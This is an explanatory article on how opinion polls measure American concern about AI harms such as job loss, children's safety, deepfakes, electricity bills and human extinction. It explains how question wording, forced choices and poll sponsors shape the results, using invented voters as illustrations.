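# Public concern about concrete AI harms and about human extinction in opinion research

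## What polls can measure: concern, priority and action

Research on public opinion about artificial intelligence (AI) covers what people expect the technology to do to them, how much that matters to them compared with everything else in their lives, and whether they act on it. Most of the evidence comes from polls, which can seem to contradict each other. In October 2026, a third of Americans said that the growth of AI carries a high risk of human extinction, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). The same month, 3% of voters told NBC News that the most important issue facing the country was AI data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, according to the magazine Reason.

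ABC asked about the size of a danger, while NBC asked which single issue comes ahead of every other, and very few issues can. Worry about AI was still common. In September, NBC News (2026) had found that 70% of more than 7,000 adults were more worried than excited about it.

Some of the gap could still come from comparing extinction with data centers, or from comparing different samples. A survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument removes most of that doubt, because the same people answered both kinds of question. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of the sample thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both. The title claims more than the survey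 shows, because a voter can care about AI and still rank two other issues above it.

Five harms run through this research:

- Job loss means that employers replace workers with AI or hire fewer people because of it.
- Children's safety covers what chatbots and other AI products may do to minors, from dangerous advice to taking the place of friends.
- Deepfakes are AI-made pictures, video or sound in which real people appear to do or say things they never did.
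- Electricity prices come in because data centers use a great deal of power, and people who live on the same grid fear higher bills.
- Extinction is the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans, which pollsters also word as a threat to human survival.

Concrete harms, such as job loss, harm to children, deepfakes and higher bills, are ones people can already encounter in daily life. Human extinction is harder to poll about because nobody has experienced it.

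### Concern, salience and willingness to act

Stated concern is how worried people say they are when a pollster names a harm and asks about it. Issue salience is how much an issue matters to them compared with other issues, for instance when they name the country's priorities or choose a candidate. Willingness to act is how ready they are to make a sacrifice for the issue, such as giving time or money or changing their vote.

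A person's strongest concerns, top priority and actions can involve different issues. Dana, an invented voter, is a bookkeeper with a twelve-year-old son. When a pollster reads her a list of AI harms, she says she is "very worried" about extinction, her job, her son's chatbot and deepfakes, but only "somewhat worried" about electricity bills. Asked for the most important issue facing the country, she names the cost of living, without a thought of AI. Two weeks later, she gives up an evening to speak against a proposed data center at a county hearing because her power bill has gone up. Electricity bills are the only AI harm she has acted on, although she rated them lowest.

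All of Dana's answers are true, but an organizer who read only her ratings would invite her to the wrong meeting. If the pollster had asked whether she would attend a rally about extinction, she could have said yes without any effort, so a stated intention is weaker evidence than an evening spent at a hearing.

Political scientists have long known that people may express an opinion in a survey without acting on it. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, an essay revising his own theory of public opinion, discusses Gabriel Lenz's finding that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions but give those positions little weight when they choose a candidate. Polls can also understate how strongly people will react to a future event. President Kennedy believed in 1963 that voters would turn him out of office if South Vietnam fell to communism. Polls at the time showed no such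 depth of feeling, but Zaller thinks Kennedy may well have been right. Jain draws a similar lesson from abortion, where polls gave little sign of how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. Low poll numbers today are therefore weak evidence about what people will do once a harm arrives.

### How the question shapes the answer

In a rating question, the pollster asks about each harm separately, either how worried the respondent is or how large the risk is. Naming the harm prompts worry. Someone who has not thought about deepfakes for months has to come up with a level of concern when asked, and can choose a high one without rating anything else lower. Respondents can therefore rate everything high, as ABC's did when majorities saw a high risk of both hacking and job losses. The political scientists Alex Kustov and James Dennison point out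 in a Good Authority explainer (2024) that a respondent can call every issue very important, although people can think deeply about only a handful. Ratings are most useful for comparing two harms on the same list, or two years with the same wording, since the prompting should raise both figures by roughly the same amount.

A forced-choice question limits respondents to the pollster's list of answers. In a typical version, Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) asks voters to choose the country's biggest issue from 16 answers, shown in random order, and then the second biggest from those that remain. The list biases the result, because respondents cannot choose a harm that the pollster left off, and splitting a harm into two entries divides its support. Forced-choice questions also rank the answers without measuring how concerned respondents are about each one or how likely they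 think it is. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents could pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% picked nuclear war. Someone who thinks extinction from any cause is next to impossible could still have picked three.

Pollsters can ask the most-important-problem question, which George Gallup developed in the 1930s, either with a list of set answers or open-ended, so that respondents reply in their own words. Pew Research Center (2026) used a similar open-ended question when it asked voters which one issue they would most like to hear candidates for Congress discuss. Open-ended questions don't suggest an answer, but the replies are spread across many issues. In surveys from 2023 to 2025 described in WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, even the most frequent term, "inflation", came from only 6.1 to 7.5% of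 respondents. Readers who treat 3% on such a question like a candidate's share of the vote will therefore underestimate how prominent the issue is.

Some polls ask whether an issue was a factor in a person's vote. Respondents can call ten issues a major factor without having to choose among them, and a "factor" need not have changed their vote. In July 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters whether they thought of their vote for Congress as a vote for or against President Trump. Among Democrats and Democratic leaners, 81% said against, compared with 5% of Republicans and Republican leaners. Most of those Democrats would presumably have voted Democratic whatever they thought of Trump that month. Similarly, when voters call data centers a factor in their vote, this shows that they had the issue in mind and held a view on it, but not that it changed how they voted.

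### What "most important problem" measures

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien has a more basic complaint about the most-important-problem question. In Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, he argues that it runs together how important an issue is to people and how badly things are going. An issue can be important without being a problem, as national defense is in a secure country. It can also be a problem of little importance. His formula for how strongly person *i* regards issue *j* as an important problem is a product:

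importance of *j* to *i* × distance between what *i* wants on *j* and what *i* gets

Each person's importance weights add up to 1, and the person tells the pollster the issue for which weight times how badly things are going is largest. Suppose Dana gives the cost of living a weight of 0.5, health care 0.3 and AI 0.2, and rates how badly each is going as 8, 5 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. The products are 4.0, 1.5 and 1.8, so she names the cost of living. If prices then settle and her 8 falls to 3, the product for the cost of living falls to 1.5 and she names AI, even though her weight and rating for AI haven't changed.

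Wlezien tested the idea on Gallup data from 1973 to 2000. He measured the state of the economy with an index of leading indicators, and the threat from abroad with the share of Americans who disliked Russia minus the share who liked it. Together, the two series accounted for just over 73% of the variation in how many people named an economic problem, just under 60% for foreign affairs, and about 68% for all other problems. The last figure matters most for AI. People were more likely to name other problems when the economy did well. The exact percentages deserve some caution, since two series that drift over 28 yearly observations can fit a third rather easily, but the economy's effect also appears in models that account for the previous year's answers.

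Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, compared answers about the most important "problem" with answers about the most important "issue" and found them strikingly similar, so changing the word does not fix the question. They concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive". If more people name AI next year, the reason may be that AI has done more damage, that people care more about it, or that a competing problem, such as rising grocery prices, has eased.

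The usual wording also makes people less likely to mention extinction, because it is about the country today. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, showed how much such wording can matter for another distant, worldwide threat. In September 2009 they asked random groups of Americans one of four open-ended questions and counted the first problem each person mentioned.

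| What respondents had to name | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem for the country today | 49% | 1% |
| Most important problem for the world today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important problem for the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious future problem for the world if nobody stops it | 10% | 25% |

The groups had only a little over 200 people each, but a telephone survey of 1,005 adults gave nearly the same result, 2% with the traditional wording and 21% with the last one. In that survey, 76% also wanted the federal government to put "a great deal" or "a lot" of effort into such future problems. Yeager and colleagues concluded that pollsters should ask both versions. There is a strong case for doing so with AI, since almost nobody who fears extinction thinks it is happening now. However, the last wording may itself influence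 answers, because "if nothing is done" invites people to picture the worst. A politician up for election next month may also reasonably care more about what voters want fixed today.

### Issue publics

A small number can also matter because it may reflect an "issue public". Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, introduced this term for a part of the population with firm opinions on a particular topic, in a country where many people have no real opinion on most topics. Krosnick (1990), in *Government policy and citizen passion*, found that the American public looks like many small issue publics and that most people belong to very few of them. Which ones they belong to depends on their self-interest, social identity and cherished values. Members think about their issue often, see the candidates as far apart on it, and hold views that are hard to change.

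Such groups can beat majorities. Good Authority cites gun control and legal immigration reform as American examples: most people support the measures in polls, while a smaller and more determined group of opponents votes, donates and writes letters. If the 3% who named data centers were an issue public of that kind, they could decide a close race. The poll figure alone doesn't show whether they are, and in a sample of 1,000 voters it represents only thirty people, too few to say much about who they are or what they do.

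Researchers disagree about whether people vote on the issues they call important. Krosnick found that they do. Niemi and Bartels (1985), in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, had found no sign in national election surveys from 1979 and 1980 that voters gave more weight to issues they rated as important. Leeper and Robison (2020), in *More Important, but for What Exactly?*, used American election surveys from 1980 to 2008 to run 48 tests of whether a candidate's closeness to a voter's own position counted for more when the voter called the issue important. The effect was positive and statistically significant in 8 tests and negative in 12. They then ran an experiment with invented candidates whose positions were assigned at random, so that voters could not simply have copied a favorite's views, and again found little evidence of the effect.

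That is strong evidence against the simplest version of the theory, though perhaps not conclusive. These studies measure importance with a kind of rating question, which again lets people call everything important, and an imprecise measure can hide a real effect. Leeper and Robison also cite much research in which people who find an issue important learn more about it and do more to express their view. On present evidence, an issue public is easier to recognize by its members' activism than by their votes.

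### Who paid for the poll

AI companies, campaign groups and party-aligned organizations pay for some of the polls on AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey in which better-informed adults were more likely to support stronger regulation. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports a poll for Navigator Research, a progressive project that publishes message guidance alongside its surveys. A sponsor can get a result that suits it without faking anything, because it chooses the questions, their order and the headline result. The wording of a report can also include judgments that the poll did not measure, as when the Future of Life Institute credits its better-informed respondents with "a healthy skepticism".

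To judge a poll, a reader needs to know the funder, the dates, the exact wording, the questions that came just before, and whether the sample represents all adults or only likely voters. AP-NORC (2026), the polling partnership of the Associated Press and the research center NORC, is a good example of disclosure. For its September 2026 poll, it names both funders, gives the field dates and the number of interviews (2,140), and notes which questions had their answers read in reverse order to half the sample. It also gives a margin of error of 2.9 points for all adults and 6.6 for the 405 independents and others without a party, so conclusions about that subgroup need more caution. Cluverius and Castro-Cornejo (2026), in *Survey of U.S. Likely Voters*, also explain how they weighted their sample and publish tables for every question.

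## How worried people say they are about each harm

Few pollsters ask about human extinction alongside more familiar harms from AI. ABC News did so in an October 2026 poll with the Washington Post and the research firm Ipsos. Adults rated the risk of various outcomes from the growth of AI, and 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. The share was 65% for the elimination of many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54% for greater economic inequality. Extinction came last, at 33%.

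Losing the ability to decide things without AI scored almost as high as job loss, even though it is a slow and rather vague harm, so the order doesn't simply run from tangible harms to abstract ones. Extinction may rank lower mainly because it is a much stronger claim. A person can easily believe that AI will make people worse at thinking for themselves without having any idea how it would kill everyone.

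YouGov found a similar order in February and March 2026, when it asked 2,177 adult citizens about technology in general. Most were very or somewhat concerned about its effects on misinformation (84%), personal privacy (83%) and children's development (79%), while 41% were concerned that a technology will end the human race. The figure for children is weak evidence about AI, because many respondents were probably thinking of phones and social media. When YouGov asked the same people which technologies had harmed society, 53% named social media and 43% named AI.

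In August 2025, Reuters and Ipsos asked 4,446 adults about AI. According to BusinessWorld, which carried the Reuters story, 77% worried that people could use AI to stir up political chaos, and 71% worried that AI would put "too many people out of work permanently". About two-thirds worried that people would give up human relationships for AI companions, and 61% were concerned about how much electricity AI needs. People can already encounter job loss in daily life, but much of the worry about it concerns a future that is nearly as hypothetical as extinction. Unemployment was 4.2% that July, so few of the 71% can have been describing mass layoffs they had seen.

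*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, comes closest to covering the four concrete harms. The center used a probability-based panel, whose members are recruited at random instead of signing themselves up. It asked what impact AI would have over the next ten years on 13 areas of life, with answers from "very positive" to "very negative". In June and July 2026, 69% of 1,320 adults expected a negative impact on privacy and data security, 61% on children's safety online, 58% on employment and jobs, and 51% on the accuracy of news and information online. When the center asked about household utility costs in February and March, 38% expected a negative impact.

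These shares are lower than those from Reuters and YouGov, probably partly because the answer scales differ. Annenberg's respondents could say that AI would do good, as 57% did for medical research, or that its good and bad effects would be equal, while a question about concern offers only degrees of worry. Someone who expects AI to create as many jobs as it destroys can say so on Annenberg's scale, but has to choose between "somewhat concerned" and "not very concerned" when asked about concern.

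Annenberg warns readers against treating its 13 areas as a single ranking, since it asked about some in spring and others in summer. It also did not ask about extinction. None of these polls rates all five harms on one scale, and none rates both electricity bills and extinction on the same scale, so the ratings can't show which of those two worries Americans more.

### One harm at a time

Most polling about AI and electricity is about data centers. In July 2026, AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute interviewed 3,424 adults. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) reports that most were at least somewhat concerned about how data centers could affect local electricity prices, water supplies and power outages. The Associated Press story on the same poll, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental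 impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026), reports that a majority were "extremely" or "very" concerned about electricity prices or the water supply. About 6 in 10 also supported limits on the number of new data centers.

In this poll, 53% of respondents were extremely or very concerned about the environmental impact of AI, but only about 3 in 10 were that concerned about the impact of meat production or air travel. The comparison is a rough check on whether people call anything alarming once a pollster brings it up, and respondents were evidently distinguishing between the topics. Some of them had hardly thought about AI's environmental impact, though. A retired woman in Jacksonville, Florida, who had seen no data centers go up in her neighborhood, told the Associated Press that the matter "hasn't come across my desk".

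Electricity bills drew the most concern in ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which the polling firm Morning Consult ran in July for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Of 2,202 registered voters, 77% were concerned that data centers "increase electricity bills for families and small businesses", including 53% who were very concerned. Voters responded to a statement that presents the increase as a fact, although the introduction calls it a "potential" effect.

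Slanted wording may have mattered less than one would expect, though. ARI asked twice about deals that data centers negotiate without public input. When the question added that this was "sidelining voters who deserve a say", 77% were concerned, compared with 75% for the plainer version. This is only weak evidence, because the same people answered both versions and some may just have wanted to be consistent. Another weakness of the list is that each item, even industrial noise, concerned roughly three-quarters of voters. The shares who were very concerned differ more, at 53% for bills and 42% for noise.

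The Pew Research Center let respondents say that data centers do some good. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, reports that 50% of 10,548 adults called data centers mostly bad for home energy costs in July and August. Annenberg's lower figure of 38% on utility costs dates from late winter, and Pew's own figure was also 38% in January. In the Annenberg survey, 26% said they were not sure.

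For children, Annenberg's 61% is the best figure from 2026, because it comes from a probability sample and concerns AI specifically. Concern was also strong, with 40% expecting a very negative impact on children's safety online, compared with 32% for jobs. But online safety covers more than chatbots, and respondents may have been thinking of scams or fake nude pictures. *Mental health chatbots for kids?* (Powell, 2026) reports a survey specifically about chatbots, in which 76% were "less than comfortable" with children using one for their mental health. That phrase includes both slight unease and outright opposition. A chatbot that stands in for a therapist is also more worrying than one that helps with fractions, so the 76% doesn't measure worry about children's use of chatbots in general.

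Pollsters have asked less about deepfakes than about the other harms. They tend to ask about something broader, such as misinformation or the accuracy of news. Reuters linked its 77% for political chaos to realistic fake videos, but respondents could have had other kinds of chaos in mind. Rafferty (2026), in *Scripps News poll*, reports that 43% of voters said in October that AI political ads had fooled them during the campaign. This figure measures experience rather than worry, and it leaves out voters who never realized they had been fooled. Those who did realize may have been worried or just annoyed.

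Greenwood (2026), in *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics*, describes a survey for the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants. It found discomfort with campaigns that use AI in public, which is probably not the result the foundation wanted, since consultants would like to use these tools. But this discomfort, again, covers more than fear of deepfakes. The best available measure of that fear is the roughly half of Americans who expect AI to make online news less accurate, and an unknown part of their concern is about faked pictures, video and sound.

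More people expect AI to be bad for employment in general than worry about their own jobs, so much of the concern about job loss is for the country or other people. In Annenberg's spring survey, 29% were worried that they could lose their own job or some of their hours because of AI. Another 30% were not working, so the share among people with jobs was about 41%, still well below the 58% who expected AI to be bad for employment in general. ABC found a smaller gap of the same kind when it asked about AI as a whole: 57% said it was bad for society and 49% said it was bad for them personally.

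### The questions side by side

The answers vary most on extinction. On September 30, 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* reported that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". ABC published its 33% figure three weeks later. The table lists both results with the other rating questions. The wording comes from the questionnaire for Annenberg and ARI, and from the published account of the results for the rest.

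| Harm | Source and date of survey | Sample | What respondents rated | Answers included | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | BusinessWorld (Reuters/Ipsos), Aug. 2025 | 4,446 adults | AI "putting too many people out of work permanently" | Concerned | 71% |
| Job loss | ABC News, Oct. 2026 | Adults in Ipsos' KnowledgePanel | Growth of AI leading to the elimination of many jobs | High risk | 65% |
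| Job loss | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 1,320 adults | AI's impact on "employment and jobs" over 10 years | Somewhat or very negative | 58% |
| Children | YouGov, Feb.–March 2026 | 2,177 adult citizens | Effects of technology on children's development | Somewhat or very concerned | 79% |
| Children | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 1,320 adults | AI's impact on "children's safety online" over 10 years | Somewhat or very negative | 61% |
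| False information | YouGov, Feb.–March 2026 | 2,177 adult citizens | Effects of technology on misinformation | Somewhat or very concerned | 84% |
| False information | BusinessWorld (Reuters/Ipsos), Aug. 2025 | 4,446 adults | Use of AI to stir up political chaos | Worried | 77% |
| False information | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 1,320 adults | AI's impact on "the accuracy of news and information online" over 10 years | Somewhat or very negative | 51% |
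| Electricity | ARI, July 2026 | 2,202 registered voters | "Data centers increase electricity bills for families and small businesses" | Somewhat or very concerned | 77% |
| Electricity | BusinessWorld (Reuters/Ipsos), Aug. 2025 | 4,446 adults | Amount of electricity needed to power AI | Concerned | 61% |
| Electricity | Ramakrishnan and Sanders (AP-NORC), July 2026 | 3,424 adults | Impact of data centers on electricity prices or water supply where they are built | Extremely or very concerned | A majority |
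| Electricity | Kennedy (Pew), July–Aug. 2026 | 10,548 adults | Data centers' effect on home energy costs | Mostly bad | 50% |
| Electricity | Annenberg, Feb.–March 2026 | 1,330 adults | AI's impact on "household utility costs" over 10 years | Somewhat or very negative | 38% |
| Extinction | Quinnipiac University Poll, Sept. 2026 | Adults nationwide | Future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | Somewhat or very concerned | 73% |
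| Extinction | YouGov, Feb.–March 2026 | 2,177 adult citizens | A technology will cause the end of the human race on Earth | Somewhat or very concerned | 41% |
| Extinction | ABC News, Oct. 2026 | Adults in Ipsos' KnowledgePanel | Human extinction due to the growth of AI | High risk | 33% |
| Extinction | Jain, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity going extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |

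The three results for job loss are within 13 points of each other, even though one pollster asked about risk, another about concern and the third about impact. Those for extinction are 46 points apart. A plausible reason is that most people are sure enough about jobs to answer pessimistically however the question is worded, while many are undecided about extinction, so small changes in wording change their answers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" employment, and close to 100% of people might have said yes to that.

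### Why worry about extinction comes out at 33%, 41% or 73%

The biggest difference between the ABC and Quinnipiac polls is which answers their headline numbers include. Quinnipiac's 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned with the 35% who were somewhat concerned, while ABC's 33% includes only people who chose "high risk". Comparing only the strongest answers, 38% and 33%, shrinks the gap from 40 points to 5. Sampling error can hardly explain a 40-point gap, and neither can events, because the polls were published so close together.

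That match could be partly luck, since calling a risk high is a judgment about the world, while being very concerned is a feeling. A parent can be very concerned about a child's operation while believing the surgeon that the risk is low. The reverse also happens. Jain showed that most voters who think AI is likely to end humanity don't put AI among their top two issues.

Intensity doesn't explain YouGov's result, however. Only 14% of its respondents were very concerned and 26% somewhat concerned (the total of 41% reflects rounding), so YouGov is still 24 points below Quinnipiac on the strongest answers alone. The verbs in the two questions probably matter. YouGov asked about concern that a technology "will cause" the end of the human race, which suggests that the respondent expects it to happen. Quinnipiac asked whether future systems "could potentially threaten" survival, a doubly hedged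 phrase that almost anyone who takes the possibility seriously can agree with. A threat to survival also includes disasters that humanity would live through.

Luis, another invented voter, thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that AI will wipe out humanity and finds that appalling. He tells Quinnipiac that he is very concerned. He tells YouGov that he is "not very concerned", because he doesn't believe any technology will actually end the human race. In ABC's poll he doesn't choose "high risk", because he is comparing extinction with hacking, which he regards as certain. He tells The Argument's pollster that extinction is unlikely. His belief is the same in all four polls, but only Quinnipiac's counts him as worried.

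YouGov also asked about technology where Quinnipiac asked about AI. Technology includes AI as well as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, so anyone who fears that AI will end the human race should also fear that a technology will. YouGov's question should therefore have produced the higher number, but it produced the lower one. Either other differences between the two polls hid the effect, or people asked about "a technology" don't think of AI, since a named danger is easier to picture. For both reasons, the 41% is a poor estimate of how many people fear extinction from AI.

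Two smaller differences between the polls may also have widened the gap. About 14% of YouGov's respondents gave no opinion, compared with 2% of Quinnipiac's. Excluding them changes the shares to 48% for YouGov and 74% for Quinnipiac, and narrows the gap from 32 points to 27. Quinnipiac also interviewed people about seven months later, after what it describes as recent warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised concern.

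The polls differ in all of these ways at once, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. To find out, a pollster would have to give different wordings to random groups from one sample, as Yeager and colleagues did with the most-important-problem question. Until then, the best summary is probably that about three in ten Americans hold a strong version of this worry. ABC's 33%, Quinnipiac's 38% and the 27% who told Jain's pollster that extinction was likely all fit that summary. A campaigner who says that three-quarters of Americans fear extinction is counting many people who are only "somewhat concerned" about the possibility. The main evidence for a lower estimate is YouGov's 14%, which comes from the question that doesn't mention AI.

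### Likelihood and severity

Luis's answers vary because he thinks extinction is unlikely but terrible. Some older evidence suggests that voters in general see it that way. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 400 registered voters and 120 AI experts in October 2023 about 18 possible harms from advanced AI. The harms appeared in random order, one per page. Participants used one slider, from 0 to 100%, to rate how likely each harm was within the next decade or two, and another, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", to rate its impact on society.

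Three of the 18 scenarios were existential: an AI government that most of humanity would reject, the collapse of civilization, and extinction. Voters and experts both rated these much less likely than the other harms but much greater in impact. Both differences were at least eleven times their standard errors, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance. Voters gave higher ratings than experts for likelihood and for impact, and they also thought the existential scenarios more likely than experts did. Greater trust in AI among voters therefore doesn't explain why extinction was low on their list.

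The exact levels are less reliable than the pattern. After Gruetzemacher and colleagues removed four voters who had failed all the attention checks and weighted the rest to resemble the electorate, their sample was about as precise as a simple random sample of 141 people. The experts had published at leading machine learning conferences, and 1.5% of the 8,000 emailed took part. Those who were unusually worried or unusually relaxed may have been more likely to respond. The survey is also three years old, and the team already expected opinions to have changed by the time they published.

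The list of harms only loosely matches the five in public debate. It includes job losses as an example of economic instability and deepfakes as an example of information warfare. It covers energy use as a source of climate damage and not in connection with bills, and it leaves out children. The extinction question didn't describe how AI might cause extinction, whereas the question on the collapse of civilization described people losing control of their food supply. That may have made collapse easier to imagine than extinction.

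The impact slider stops at "catastrophic", so it can understate how much worse people think extinction would be than other harms. Suppose a voter gives an upheaval in the job market a likelihood of 70% and an impact of 50 out of 100, and gives extinction a likelihood of 10% and the maximum impact of 100. Multiplying likelihood by impact gives 35 for jobs and 10 for extinction. But if this voter thinks extinction would be twenty times as bad as the upheaval, its impact would be 1,000 and its score would be 100. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not test whether people multiply likelihood by impact, and many probably don't. The example shows only that the same beliefs can support either ranking, depending on how much weight severity gets.

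This may also explain why ABC's and Quinnipiac's results were so different. When people are asked whether a risk is high, they may think mostly about how likely it is, which is where extinction scores lowest. When they are asked how concerned they are about something that could happen, they can also consider how bad it would be. If so, the 33% and the 73% are both accurate, but the first mainly reflects likelihood, while the second also reflects severity. The study can't confirm this because it included neither question.

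### How much weight the ratings can bear

Some respondents know very little about AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 24% had heard, read or seen little or nothing about it, but only 7% gave no opinion on how it would affect jobs. So at least 17% of the sample gave an opinion despite having little or no exposure to the subject. Their answers may reflect a general feeling about technology, the economy or the people in charge.

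People's ratings were moderately consistent over time. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its surveys, about four months apart, and compared each person's answers. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.64 for AI's overall impact on the country and 0.55 for data centers in the respondent's own area. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone had kept exactly the same position relative to the others, and 0 would mean that the earlier answers did not help predict the later ones. Many people therefore had a real leaning, but plenty of them gave a noticeably different answer the second time. Annenberg has no such figure for extinction, but it would be surprising if those answers were more stable, because they depend strongly on the question's wording.

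Even with these caveats, it is reasonably safe to say that worry about job loss, children and false information is more common than worry about extinction. Job loss led extinction by 32 points in ABC's poll. In YouGov's, children's development led it by 38 points and misinformation by 43. Weakly held answers could hardly reverse gaps that large, although YouGov asked about technology as a whole, not just AI. Worry about electricity bills is probably also more common than worry about extinction, but that rests on comparing different polls.

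Most people who worry about extinction also worry about more immediate harms. YouGov found that 84% of respondents were concerned about misinformation and 41% about the end of the human race. Those figures add up to 125%, so at least 25% of respondents must have been concerned about both. That is at least six in ten of those concerned about the end of the human race, and the true share is probably higher. People who worry about extinction are also a sizable group. In ABC's poll, 34% of adults saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, and almost as many saw a high risk that it would lead to human extinction.

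## What people choose when they must pick one worry

A forced-choice question can make a small difference between two worries look large. Suppose 100 people all rate their worry about job loss at 9 out of 10 and their worry about extinction at 8. The averages differ by only one point, and a pollster who counts everyone at 7 or above as worried will report 100% for both. If the pollster then asks the same people which of the two worries them more, all 100 will choose job loss.

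Suppose 100 people all rate their worry about job loss at 9 and about extinction at 8. If they must pick one, all 100 will pick job loss, just as they would if they had rated extinction at 1. Real respondents disagree about the order, so the split is rarely so lopsided. If 40 of the 100 swap their two ratings, the averages become 8.6 for job loss and 8.4 for extinction, and people choose job loss by 60 to 40. A newspaper could truthfully report either that people are about equally worried about both or that job loss beats extinction by 20 points.

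### A long list without a forced choice

Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, ran the largest survey of American fears about AI. It questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over through YouGov's online panel in November and December 2025. Job loss was the most common fear, at 64%, followed by losing the ability to think for oneself (56%) and misinformation (52%). Job loss came first among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%), and in every state. A rogue AI that destroys civilization came last of the 20 harms listed, at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking*.

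Respondents could mark every harm that concerned them personally, though, rather than having to choose one. They rated their worry on a five-point scale, and Anthropic counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried". The 64% is therefore a rating, and it is consistent with the other ratings. Job loss led rogue AI by 37 points in this survey and extinction by 32 points in ABC's poll.

Asking respondents to mark harms on a list probably lowered all the shares. For 17 of the 20 harms, fewer than half of respondents marked that they were worried. When ARI asked voters about data centers one item at a time, roughly three-quarters were concerned about each item. A respondent who feels slightly uneasy about rogue AI can skip it in a long list, but has to give some answer when a pollster asks about it directly. This may be one reason the 27% is so far below the 73% whom the Quinnipiac University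 Poll found concerned about a threat to human survival, even though both figures include people who were only somewhat worried.

Anthropic did limit people's choices when it asked about their hopes. They could pick three from a list of 17, and curing diseases came first with 48%. The most common fear drew 64%, but that doesn't show it is more widespread than the most common hope, because people weren't limited to three fears. Anthropic itself warns that the two sets of numbers aren't comparable.

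### How the list shapes the result

In January 2026, the polling company Public First surveyed 2,093 adults for POLITICO. Higher electricity costs were the top concern for 29%, blackouts for 24% and job loss for 21%, according to Draeger's (2026) RealClearPolling article, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. Draeger describes the last group as most concerned about job loss "as AI improves", which makes it sound as if Americans fear AI more for their power bills than for their jobs.

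The question in *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) was narrower. Respondents chose the main drawback of building data centers in the United States, and the other answers included the cost to taxpayers, noise and damage to the environment. It is rather surprising that 21% chose job losses, because supporters gave job creation as one of the top reasons to build data centers. Many of the 21% were probably thinking of AI in general. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, job losses came first, with 30%.

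Electricity costs were again the top concern in a summer poll about data centers. Issues & Insights (2026) asked respondents which of six possible effects of a large data center near their community would concern them most, and 37% picked higher electricity costs. Another 21% picked greater demand on the grid. Both this list and POLITICO's had two entries about electricity, so some people who chose blackouts or the grid might otherwise have chosen bills. If anything, the two polls understate how far electricity prices lead the other drawbacks.

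These results can't show how worry about electricity compares with worry about harms unrelated to data centers. Dana, the bookkeeper from the first section, worries less about her power bill than about any other AI harm, but she would pick it in the Issues & Insights poll because deepfakes and her son's chatbot would not come from the new data center down the road.

Even in polls about data centers, electricity prices are not always the top concern. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, describes a poll in which the effect on community life mattered more to many Americans than the effect on power bills. The Harvard political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere told Axios he was surprised that jobs and growth mattered as much as prices (*Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows*, 2026). He added that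 people don't often voice concerns about quality of life clearly in public debate. A pollster who draws answer options from that debate could easily omit quality of life.

Scams ranked first in a JL Partners poll that included them as an option. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the polling firm asked more than 3,000 people for their top three concerns, and 37% chose AI-enabled fraud, 32% inaccurate chatbots, 28% surveillance and 24% a loss of human creativity. These figures come from *America's AI Fears Exposed* (2026), a blog's version of a Daily Mail report, so they deserve less trust than a pollster's own tables.

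The article gives no figure for job loss. If job loss wasn't on the list, respondents couldn't choose the most common fear in Anthropic's survey. If it was, no more than 37% picked it, which would be a low share for a harm that worries 64% of people when they can choose as many as they like. The article also reports that 14% ranked children's safety as their number one concern. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 37% who put scams in their top three, because a harm is much more likely to be in someone's top three than to be their first choice.

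Scams can also rank high when people rate their concerns. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and psychology, asked people to rate 16 concerns about AI. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control were rated highest, Travis M. reports in *What's scaring people about AI?*. When scams are missing from a ranking of AI fears, it may be because nobody asked about them.

### Electricity with a price attached

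POLITICO's poll also measured how support for a new local data center changed if it raised people's energy bills. At first, 37% supported one in their area. Draeger reports that support dropped to 23% if it added $5 to their monthly bill, and to 12% if it added $50.

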